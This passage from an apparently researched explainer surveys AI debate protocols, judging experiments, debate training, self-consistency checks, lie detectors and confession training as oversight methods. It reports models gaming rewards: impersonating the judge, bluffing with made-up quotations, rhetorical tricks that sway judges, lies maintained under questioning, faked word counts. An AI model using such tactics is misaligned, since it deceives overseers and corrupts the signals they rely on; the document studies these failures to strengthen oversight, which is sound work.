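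The protection against dishonesty does not require stability. A prover that can find only a delicate argument will tend to lose even when its answer is correct. Rejecting a correct answer is safer than accepting a wrong one, but it could make the method useless for a proof or computer program in which every step matters. The prover can sometimes avoid this by adding evidence. For example, a programmer could supply many overlapping tests so that the case for the program does not depend on any one of them.

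Each round must also have few claims, because the guarantee's bound on the estimator's computing power grows very quickly with their number. With ten claims, one factor in the bound is already about a billion (2 to the 30th power). The honest prover's guaranteed reward can also be tiny. If ρ is 4 and the argument has three levels below the main question, that reward is only 1/256 of a point, which might be difficult to detect in noisy training.

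The original 2025 version of the theory had an error in its main theorem because of the way it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are coauthors of the revised version of July 2026. The corrected guarantee against dishonest provers still holds only on average across questions, so a prover might get away with a false answer to a few of them. The estimator's strategy also depends on the particular prover it faces.

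### A protocol with random checks

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both limitations. The prover again breaks its answer into smaller claims, but it also marks which are true. The challenger first calculates the argument's sensitivity, ρ. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise, the challenger picks a claim at random, with more important claims more likely to be chosen, and the prover must defend it in the same way.

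Suppose a debate is about whether most of the 99 papers on a subject support some conclusion. The prover says 66 do. If the conclusion lacks majority support, at most 49 papers support it, so the prover must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A challenger who picks one of the 66 at random has about a one-in-four chance of finding an error. If the prover had claimed only 50 supporting papers, a single error could change the result, and the challenger might have to check all 50. With a limit of 4 on ρ, the prover would lose for relying on a majority that thin.

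An obfuscated argument gives the prover no advantage because the challenger doesn't need to know which claims are false. Zhang and colleagues' random checks on a conference schedule follow the same logic, but it suits a schedule poorly because breaking one requirement out of 100 makes the schedule wrong. The new protocol excludes arguments that a single error can overturn, unless the overseer accepts a high ρ and many more checks.

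If the argument has *d* levels, one run of the protocol catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ at 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 runs would give a 95 percent chance of catching it. If each claim breaks into 99 smaller ones, checking everything would mean judging about 970,000 claims. But if each claim breaks into ten that must all be true, ρ is 10 and the chance falls to 1 in 1,000. Random checking then saves no work, because there are only 1,000 claims at the bottom level.

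These guarantees apply to every question, not just to the average one. Honesty is also the best strategy for each side regardless of what the other does, which should make training easier. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on such arguments if it treats human judgment as a black box, using a person's answers but no information about how the person reaches them. So better rules for the debaters won't be enough to make long, fragile arguments easy to check. Researchers would also have to use some knowledge of how people judge, or find a structure in the problem that the current theory ignores.

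The protocol still assumes that an honest prover can answer all the smaller claims, and that everyone accepts the rule for combining them. In the example, people have to agree that a majority of papers should settle the question. A dishonest prover might prefer to argue about that rule, as the debaters at OpenAI did when they set misleading terms for a physics problem.

Neither prover-estimator debate nor the protocol from Li and colleagues includes cross-examination. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists as an open problem whether a new version of prover-estimator debate could bring back counterarguments and cross-examination without bringing back obfuscated arguments. The question matters because the proofs assume that every smaller claim has a definite answer, which leaves out the shifting meanings that led Barnes and colleagues to question copies. A challenger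 who randomly picks the claim "there are two primes between 5 and 10" still needs to know whether 5 counts.

The proofs also assume that the human judge answers the last, smallest question correctly. Irving and colleagues worried about this in 2018, because people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. A debate might end on a premise that both AI systems accept but the judge does not. Narrow questions can also be hard, as they were for the mock jurors in Chorn and Kovera's experiment.

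## Does debate help a judge reach the right answer?

Researchers have tested how well ordinary people and fairly weak AI models judge AI debates. In a typical experiment, two debaters argue over a question with a known answer, and the researchers count how often the judge picks the right side. They compare this with the judge's accuracy after consultancy, or before hearing any argument.

### Early experiments with a hidden text

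In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people argue over reading-comprehension questions about long texts. One or two rounds of argument did not make the judges significantly more accurate.

Michael and colleagues got a better result the next year, with debate working better than consultancy. Julian Michael explains in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research, that the debaters had read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge could not see, and could show the judge certified quotes from it. In 52 percent of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent who knows the story can quote that evidence. But some judges stopped the debate too early, and in 46 percent of the wrong verdicts after debate, the honest debater could have made better use of the story.

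Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found a similar benefit when AI models debated. They point out that a judge who hears nothing against a consultant's answer can't tell whether the consultant is hiding contrary evidence or none exists.

These are good reasons to give an opponent access to the records, but they don't show whether debate helps a judge who already has all the information and cannot work out what follows from it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used AI judges and included tasks in which no text was hidden from the judge. On those tasks, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge for an answer directly.

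### People with mistaken beliefs

A judge may also begin with the wrong idea. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied this with claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which many people have firm views. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of statements, one true and one false, on each of ten less familiar subjects, such as exascale computers and lab-grown embryo models. In one pair, the first statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second is that it funded early research into them and then gave up. Someone who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably choose the second.

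The study had 507 participants in five experiments, and about half of them began with the wrong general belief. In the main debate experiment, each person chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3 percent (38 of 92 people) to 57.6 percent (53 of 92). In the consultancy experiment, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, although people became more confident.

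The debate group improved by an amount that would be unlikely if debate had no effect. It is less clear that debate worked better than consultancy. The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve, and it finished only nine points above, a gap that could easily arise by chance in groups this small. Its final accuracy was also not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The results are decent evidence that debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but weaker evidence that it made people better judges than a single adviser would have.

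After the debate, the researchers also asked some people about a different statement on the same subject. Of these, 58.4 percent answered correctly, compared with 50.6 percent before the debate. The difference was not statistically significant. If it held up, it would be encouraging, because it would mean that people had learned something about the subject.

People who were confident in their judgment after a debate were more likely to be right. Across the debate and group discussion experiments, 61.3 percent of judgments made after reading a debate were correct, compared with 75 percent of those made with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100. An overseer could accept these confident judgments and send the others for further checking, but only 28 percent of judgments met this threshold.

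One weakness is that no subject experts checked the statements. For example, the researchers counted people as starting with a mistaken general belief if they thought nobody had yet made human organs with 3D printing, though that view is defensible.

### When AI judges benefit

AI developers cannot ask a person to judge every answer a model gives during training, so they often use another AI model instead. Carro and colleagues had eight models judge the same debates. Most of the models could already answer most of the questions correctly, and debate had no consistent effect on accuracy. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though this could have been chance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, no better than guessing.

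The researchers also told AI judges to adopt a general belief that was either true or false. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement 13.1 percent of the time before the debate and 8.1 percent afterwards. This result is hard to interpret because the researchers told the model both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. A model that kept giving wrong answers may have been unable to recognize the better argument, or it may have been following the first instruction.

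In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal examined when debate helps an AI judge. One copy of a strong model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy, the critic, decides whether it agrees and argues for its view. A weaker model, which sees the full problem and the solution, then judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the first copy defends its solution without a critic.

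They scored judges with a measure called macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge who approves everything does badly. They also read samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had done its own checking:

| Strong model and its judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Own checking without a critic | Own checking in debate |
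|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the judge's instructions | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims, for example by working through an input on which the critic said a program would fail. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objection as if it were testimony. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring how much better the critic is than the judge, and whether the judge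 checks the critic's claims, before relying on debate. The advice is sensible, but with only five pairs, other differences between the models could explain the pattern.

In the pairs that benefited, the judges' approval rate for incorrect solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct solutions about as often as before. For training, approving fewer incorrect solutions is more useful than rejecting fewer correct ones, because approving a wrong answer teaches a model to produce more like it.

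*When does debate help a weak judge?*, an updated account by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal that adds mathematics problems, concludes that a weak judge benefits from debate only if its ability is above a certain level. This makes debate less attractive for supervising a very strong system with a very weak overseer. The judge can rely on the critic to find a flaw, but must be able to confirm it. Mock jurors often failed to do this even after a lawyer had pointed out the problem with an expert's research.

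### Panels of judges

Courts use several jurors partly so that one person's peculiarities do not decide a case. According to Carro and colleagues, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argued in 2026 that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, and that a diverse jury might reduce this risk.

Diversity among judges affects how much voting helps. If each judge is right 60 percent of the time and they make their mistakes independently, a majority of three is right about 65 percent of the time and a majority of seven about 71 percent. If all seven judges are copies of one model, they will tend to be wrong about the same questions, and the extra votes will add little accuracy. Voting can also reduce accuracy. If a debater's trick leaves each judge right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of seven independent judges will be right about 29 percent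 of the time.

Carro and colleagues tested panels of people and of AI models. The majority vote among people was right in 43.1 percent of cases before the debate and 62.5 percent afterwards. When the researchers gave more weight to confident votes, accuracy was 45.8 percent before the debate and 65.3 percent afterwards, the highest figure for people in the study.

These gains look larger than the gain for individuals mostly because the starting points were low. In the data used for the votes, individuals were right about 61 percent of the time after the debate, so a simple majority vote added very little. Weighting the votes by confidence added about four points, which fits the finding that confident people were more often right.

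Discussion did not help people either. Groups of two to four participants talked for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent. In another experiment, each person discussed the debate with two AI models, one arguing for each statement. Accuracy rose by three points, but the increase was not significant.

Discussion could make AI panels less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. Accuracy fell most, from 92.6 to 81.9 percent, on panels where two of the three started with the correct answer. A lone judge with the correct answer switched more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer.

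Mixed panels of seven, drawn from five models and given different personal backgrounds to imitate, did better. Discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent, while panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 got slightly worse. This supports the idea of a diverse jury, but it isn't clear whether the different models or the invented backgrounds caused the improvement. The debaters also argued for fixed statements, so the experiment didn't test the danger that concerns Voudouris and colleagues, which is that debaters will look for claims that fool the whole panel.

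### Rhetoric that moves the verdict

An honest debater may refute a false argument and still lose if the judge prefers the way the other side speaks. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with four detective stories. In each debate, one AI model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, and both had to keep to the facts of the story. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches with one of four techniques:

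- *Anchoring* uses the first information the judge hears to influence later judgments.
- *Verbosity* adds another supporting reason and makes the speeches longer.
- *Fallacies* put faulty reasoning into the argument, such as a false choice between two options.
- *Jargon* adds technical or legal language that contributes nothing to the case.

The researchers applied the manipulation techniques equally often to the honest and dishonest sides, so they could separate the effect of rhetoric from the effect of truth. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit. On average, using one of the techniques raised a side's chance of winning by 8.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 2.9 to 14.2), enough to turn an even split among judges into about 59 percent for that side.

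Before using a manipulated debate, the researchers showed it to six AI judges and compared their verdicts with those on the original version. They kept the debate only if at least one judge moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away from it. Otherwise, they generated a new version and tested that. The 8.6 points are therefore the effect of manipulations that had already worked on at least one AI judge, and a typical attempt would probably have a smaller effect. But a debater in training would select its arguments in a similar way, by trying many approaches and keeping those that won.

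No single technique had a statistically significant effect. The estimates were all in the expected direction, from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but only about 80 people judged debates with any one technique, so the plausible range for verbosity ran from slightly below zero to 22 points. The researchers also had to apply a stricter standard because running four tests raised the chance that one would look significant by luck. Combining all the participants gave a much more precise estimate, so the study provides good evidence that these techniques work as a group, but it cannot show which of them work or whether one is stronger than another.

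The design also weakened the opponent, because the researchers rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged. An opponent who could reply to the new version might have pointed out the false choice or asked what the jargon meant. This is a serious limitation, because debate is meant to let each side expose the other's tricks.

About 60 percent of the judges chose whichever side spoke first. They were right 63 percent of the time when the honest side opened and 41 percent when it came second. The first speakers may have had better material, because the same side always opened in each story and there were only four stories. If speaking order did sway the judges, that would be worrying, but showing each debate in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did, is an easy way to reduce the effect.

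Judges who noticed the manipulation seemed to resist it. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the others. But Liu and colleagues asked about bias after the verdict, and someone who has just voted against a speaker may be quicker to call that speaker biased. They also found that people who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who relied on other things, such as a suspect's motive. Researchers could easily test whether judges do better when asked to list the physical evidence before deciding.

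Oisin Suttle and David Lillis, researchers in Ireland, had AI models argue legal cases before 20 other models. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?*, they assigned the advocates to sides at random and repeated the procedure 24,000 times, so any preference for one advocate had to come from the arguments rather than the case. They concluded that AI judges can also be talked into a verdict, "sometimes to a striking degree", The Irish Times reports in *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026). A judge should respond to good arguments, so this result is troubling only to the extent that the winning advocates were more persuasive without being more correct.

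### Using debate to train a model

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, but most of the later experiments used models that had not been trained to debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first study to show that this training helps a judge answer questions about a text the judge cannot see. The study still assigned each debater an answer to defend, so it could not test whether the training makes a model's own answers more accurate.

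Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model tries many answers, an AI judge scores them, and the model learns to give answers like those that scored well. Reward hacking means the model learns to get high scores without doing the task better, which is a particular danger when the judge is weaker than the model it scores.

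The team at Google DeepMind trained a version of the Gemini 2.5 Flash model on difficult competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Each debate had three steps:

1. The model, in a role called Alice, writes a solution.
2. The same model, in a role called Bob, sees the solution and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the experiment.
3. The judge reads both and decides eight times whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six of the eight verdicts favor Alice, she gets 0.75 points and Bob gets 0.25.

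The judge never saw the correct answers and did not learn during training. The researchers compared debate with two alternatives, one in which the judge read Alice's solution without a critique, and one in which an answer key replaced the judge:

| What determines the model's score | Highest accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy falls while the score keeps rising |
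| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stays near its highest level |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

Debate therefore closed about 45 percent of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key (2.1 of 4.7 points), which is a modest gain. The last column of the table is more important, because a developer with no answer key cannot see when accuracy starts to fall and so won't know when to stop training.

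Without a critic, Alice learned crude ways to manipulate the judge. By the time training was 30 percent complete, about 90 percent of her solutions included comments that pretended to come from the judge or from Bob. She also declared that problems were flawed and used authoritative language in place of reasoning. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob as her critic, Alice still took shortcuts but did not learn to impersonate the others. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) also finds a basic flaw in training a model on its own verdicts without a reference answer, because a favorable verdict does not guarantee that the answer is right.

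Some of debate's apparent stability may have come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues made the learning steps in debate a quarter of the size to keep the two roles in balance, and they spent only half of the training on Alice's solutions. A model that learns more slowly will probably take longer to learn to fool the judge. Slower training cannot easily explain why debate reached a higher peak, but that difference is small and comes from only three training runs without a critic and four with one.

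The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. Bob then learned to bluff. He made up quotations from Alice's solution, accused her of misreading the question and wrote in capital letters, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and brought Alice's accuracy close to its level in debates with the stronger judge. But Elasky and colleagues found that replies made almost no difference, probably because their critics had not been trained to win regardless of the truth, so there were fewer bluffs to expose.

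In another test, Alice had instructions to give wrong answers. She did so at first, but training soon overrode the instructions, and her accuracy reached about the same peak as before. This is mildly reassuring, but a dishonest habit acquired during training could be much harder to remove than one that comes from a single instruction.

### The critic can exploit the judge too

In some runs, Bob had instructions to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because he earned points only when the judge ruled against Alice. Some of his objections identified steps Alice had skipped, while others were quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

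In early trials without a word limit, Bob's critiques became much longer and he won on nearly every problem, because the judge was biased toward long answers. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless the designers restrict them. Their word limits prevented this but also stopped Bob from explaining subtle errors properly. A word limit guards against one known weakness, and a more capable critic might find another that it can exploit within 150 words.

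They describe a similar experiment by another team in 2026, also with mathematics problems and a weaker AI judge. The model's solutions again became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with baseless objections. So a model can improve even while its judge gets worse. That might be acceptable to someone who only wants better solutions, but it is a failure for an overseer who relies on the verdict to decide whether a particular solution is right.

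A further experiment suggests that the judge may limit how much debate can achieve. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train Bob in two ways. He learned to classify Alice's solutions well when they rewarded him for doing so correctly, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. This may be because the judge was hard to persuade or its verdicts were too erratic to learn from.

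Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary trials, a critic that did not learn alongside Alice was no better than having no critic. Other researchers they cite approximated training by generating many responses and keeping the best, and found that a critic helped but that improving it this way added little. If a fixed critic is enough, developers could avoid much of the risk that the critic learns to bluff.

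### Debates with little questioning

Khan and colleagues let judges ask the debaters clarifying questions after each round, and Elasky and colleagues tried something similar in preliminary tests. Neither team found that the questions made judges significantly more accurate. This is not surprising, because the judge usually knows less than the debaters about where the argument is weak.

A debater would know better what to ask, but none of the four main 2026 studies let one debater question the other or used Barnes and colleagues' rule for questioning a saved copy of the opponent. Both kinds of questioning would be straightforward to add, since the debaters are programs. Liu and colleagues' detective stories would be a good place to start. If one side's case depends on jargon or a false choice, the other could ask for a plain definition or a third possibility, and researchers could see whether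 the 8.6-point advantage shrinks.

The debates were also short. Each side in Carro and colleagues' study had 300 words in total, and Bob had at most 150 in the main training experiments. That is enough to point out a skipped step in a mathematics solution, but not to argue about a large computer program or a scientific study with many parts. None of these teams set out to test obfuscated arguments.

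The debaters in all four studies were weaker than the best models available by December 2026. More capable debaters would be better at both finding flaws and hiding them. Michael and colleagues expected judges to become more accurate as debaters improve, although they recognized that dishonest debaters would become more skillful too. Which effect is larger may depend on how well the judge can follow the criticism.

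Nobody in these studies trained debaters against human judges. Kenton and colleagues trained theirs against an AI model, and Liu and colleagues told theirs which techniques to use. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, warned that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge, or even win with bribes and threats it could not carry out, as long as the judge believed them. Training against people would be slow and expensive because it takes a very large number of verdicts. A cheaper test would be to train debaters against AI judges and then show the winning arguments to people to see whether they fall for the same tricks.

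## Can an overseer expose a false claim by questioning one AI system?

People who doubt an AI system's answer usually have no second system to argue the other side, so they question the same system again. In 2024 a New York judge did this to check an expert's calculation.

### The judge who questioned Copilot

Susan Weber managed her nephew's trust, which owned a house in the Bahamas. She sold the house in 2022 for $485,000, and her nephew complained that she should have sold it long before and invested the money. His expert, Charles Ranson, estimated the loss by assuming a sale in 2004, with $250,000 going into a Vanguard index fund. Ranson had checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, but could not remember what he had typed or say what sources Copilot had used.

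In *Matter of Weber* (2024), Judge Schopf writes that he responded by asking Copilot what $250,000 put into the fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. On three court computers, it gave $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. Schopf conceded that the differences were not large, but thought that any variation called into question Copilot's reliability as a source of evidence.

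The figures differ by only about 0.3 percent. If the question has one right answer, at least two of them are wrong. Nobody could rely on getting Ranson's result by repeating his check. But the test did not show that Ranson's own figure was wrong, and an error of 0.3 percent would hardly matter to an award of damages. Three identical figures would not have shown that Copilot was right, either. Calculating the sum from the fund's published returns would have been more useful.

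Schopf also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, and it replied that experts should verify them. He took this as a sign that its developers recognize the need for human supervision. He may be right, but Copilot would presumably give the same advice about a correct figure.

Schopf had already rejected Ranson's opinion on other grounds, so none of this decided the case. The records and ordinary questioning had shown that the trust did not control the house until 2008, that Ranson's damages report ignored the house's sale price, and that he had no expertise in Bahamian property. Schopf also ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that courts should first hold a hearing on whether specialists generally accept the method.

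### Questioning a system until it contradicts itself

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) automates the search for inconsistent statements. One language model, the examinee, makes a claim. Another, the examiner, asks questions about it, follows up for up to five rounds, and then declares the claim correct or incorrect. In one example, the examinee claimed that the Greek god of marriage was Hera. When the examiner asked who the god of marriage was, the examinee named Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected the claim.

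Cohen and colleagues had ChatGPT examine its own claims three times and took the majority verdict. This caught between 76 and 84 percent of the false claims, depending on the set of questions, while asking ChatGPT whether it was sure caught only 18 to 36 percent. The successful examinations usually included questions about facts that had to be true if the claim was. But contradictions in ChatGPT's answers may not fully explain the result, because the examiner was the same model as the examinee and could also have judged the claims from its own knowledge.

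An examiner looking for contradictions won't find any if the examinee's false answers agree with one another. In a sample that Cohen and colleagues read closely, the examinee had given false supporting answers in about 80 percent of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim. One examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight corners, when it has six, and answered eight again when the examiner asked how many it has.

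A simpler check is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. According to *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), this check relies on the idea that several lines of reasoning can reach a hard problem's one right answer, while mistakes lead to different answers.

Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, developed a more elaborate check called SpikeScore. They continue the conversation after the first answer, for twenty turns in all. At each turn *k*, a classifier reads the numerical activity inside the model and estimates the probability, *S*, that the answer is false. SpikeScore is the largest value of

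|*S*(*k*+1) − 2*S*(*k*) + *S*(*k*−1)|

over the conversation. Estimates of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3 in successive turns give 1.3, while a steady rise from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0.4 gives zero.

In Deng and colleagues' tests, the average score after a false answer was more than twice the average after a true one. But the scores after false answers also varied more, so the score from a single conversation could be misleading. They tested fairly small open models, and their method requires access to a model's internal activity, which most users of commercial systems don't have.

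### How much a contradiction proves

A contradiction shows that at least one statement is false, but the false one may be an answer to a follow-up question rather than the original claim. How strongly a contradiction counts against the original claim depends on how often true claims also lead to contradictions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an overseer thinks a claim has a 5 percent chance of being false. False claims produce a contradiction in 40 percent of interviews and true ones in 10 percent. Among 1,000 such claims, the results would be:

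| | False claims | True claims |
|---|---|---|
| Interview produces a contradiction | 20 | 95 |
| Interview produces none | 30 | 855 |

Of the 115 claims that produce a contradiction, only 20 are false, so a contradiction should raise the overseer's suspicion that a claim is false from 5 percent to about 17 percent. That may justify a proper check, but not rejecting the claim. An interview without a contradiction lowers the suspicion only to 3.4 percent. If the overseer had initially thought the claim equally likely to be true or false, the same contradiction would raise the suspicion to 80 percent.

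Cohen and colleagues' examiner did better than these invented rates. Their figures imply that it rejected about 3 to 15 percent of true claims, so a rejection would raise a 5 percent suspicion to roughly 20 to 60 percent, depending on the set of questions. Repeating the interview also helps. Under the invented rates, three contradictions in three independent interviews would raise 5 percent to 77 percent, but interviews of one system on one subject are rarely independent, so the increase is usually smaller.

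An AI system can contradict itself even when its claim is true, partly because AI systems make careless mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four that require the same kind of reasoning. On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly. When a family counted only if the model answered all four questions correctly four times each, their average fell to 86 percent.

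An overseer who distrusted a model after a single wrong answer in sixteen tries would therefore distrust these leading models on about one in seven families of questions, although at least 96 percent of their individual answers were right. Kelly and colleagues also found that failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in the same family. A mistake on a related question is therefore a poor reason to reject the disputed answer.

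Pressure from the questioner can also produce contradictions. Deng and colleagues cite research showing that models often abandon their position when a user repeatedly challenges it. Like the children whom Zajac and Hayne questioned, a model may change its answer because of the questioning, whether or not the first answer was true.

### Wrong in the same way every time

A system can also repeat a false answer without wavering. Kelly and colleagues' results make it possible to work out how often a model gives a mixture of right and wrong answers when asked the same question four times:

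| Model | Right all four times | Mixed | Failed all four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.5% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 93.8% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.5% | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52.6% | 31.0% | 16.4% |

GPT-6.2 Astra, the most accurate model in the study, was about five times as likely to answer a question wrong all four times as to give a mix of right and wrong answers. Repeating the question would therefore expose many of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's errors but few of Astra's, yet overseers most need help with the strongest systems. This comparison is a little too pessimistic, because the four wrong answers might differ from one another, and an overseer would notice that. Most of the errors involved reading images, so the pattern may be different for other tasks.

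Other research also finds that agreement is a weak sign of truth. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) measured how well a model's agreement with itself predicted whether its most common answer was correct. The correlation was positive in all twelve comparisons but never above 0.6. When at least 80 percent of the answers from GPT-4.1, an older model, agreed, the most common answer was still wrong 48 percent of the time. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* cites a finding by Tan and colleagues that detectors based on consistency do worse than chance on errors a model repeats. This makes sense, because these detectors use repetition as a sign of truth.

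In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that more self-consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even after controlling for the models' scores on standard tests. Doctors who chose a model for its consistency might therefore choose a worse one.

Developers may also make contradictions rarer. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that models should be trained to give consistent answers to related questions, partly because many failures are hard to detect from single answers. Such training could correct false beliefs that conflict with true ones. But a model could also become consistent by changing its other answers to fit a false belief, which would leave an overseer with fewer contradictions to find.

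### Testing for lies

An AI system may give a false answer because it doesn't know the right one or because it is being insincere. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) counted an answer as a lie if it was false and the model answered the same question correctly under normal conditions. They found that GPT-3.5 never admitted a lie when asked "Did you just lie?" and stood by its lies more than 80 percent of the time when asked other follow-up questions.

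They therefore tried an indirect approach:

1. After the suspected lie, they ask the model 48 fixed yes-or-no questions unrelated to it.
2. They reset the conversation after each question, so that one answer cannot influence the next.
3. A simple statistical program, trained on known lies and honest answers, estimates from the pattern of replies whether the model has lied.

Some of the questions are nonsense, such as whether "swift idea quakes" are green. A liar cannot easily prepare a safe answer to a question with no right answer.

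The method was almost perfect at recognizing lies that the researchers had instructed GPT-3.5 to tell. It was weaker when the model lied to achieve a goal, such as selling a faulty product, scoring 0.76 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When models agreed with a user's mistaken suggestion, the method scored 0.42, worse than guessing, although using the probabilities behind each yes-or-no answer raised this to 0.74.

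Three years later, Cooney, Africa and Irving at the UK's AI Security Institute tested the method on newer models in *Did you lie?* (2026). They trained thirteen models to hide something. One acted on the belief that its user was a woman, choosing feminine forms when it translated the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender. They checked that the models' written reasoning showed the hidden belief, because a model that has only learned to repeat a false sentence may not be lying.

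Each detector's score is the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it cleared. Asking unrelated questions scored 0.85 on lies the models were instructed to tell, but 0.50, no better than guessing, on lies they were trained to tell. The kind of lie seems to matter as well as the training, because the method also did badly when instructions alone made a model hide the user's gender. A detector that reads the model's internal activity as it answers a question about whether it lied fell less, from 0.81 on instructed lies to 0.65 on trained ones.

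Adding a direct question about honesty does not reliably help such detectors. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes" before reading the model's internal activity. This improved detection on some tests with Llama models but worsened it with Qwen models.

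Even a perfect lie detector would miss honest mistakes. When Pacchiardi and colleagues replaced a truthful model's correct answers with wrong ones, their detector still rated lying as unlikely. That is the right result for a lie detector, but it means that a low rating gives an overseer little assurance that an answer is true.

Models are also unreliable when asked about their own behavior. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared what models predicted they would do in a described situation with what they did. When the questions were about the models themselves, the correlation was only 0.04, and the models understated their harmful behavior. When the questions were about AI assistants in general, the correlation was 0.16, so the little that models got right seems to come from general knowledge about AI rather than insight into themselves.

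### Rewarding a model for confessing

If models do not volunteer the truth about their conduct, developers can try to train them to. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a report after its answer. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, states whether it followed each one and notes any uncertainties. During training, a separate grader rewards the report only for honesty, and nothing in the report affects the reward for the original answer. Prosecutors sometimes give a witness immunity for a similar reason, so that what the witness admits cannot be used to prosecute them.

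In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote the supposed word count after each sentence, which could fool a grader that was bad at counting. The first sentence was labeled "(12)" but had 11 words. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

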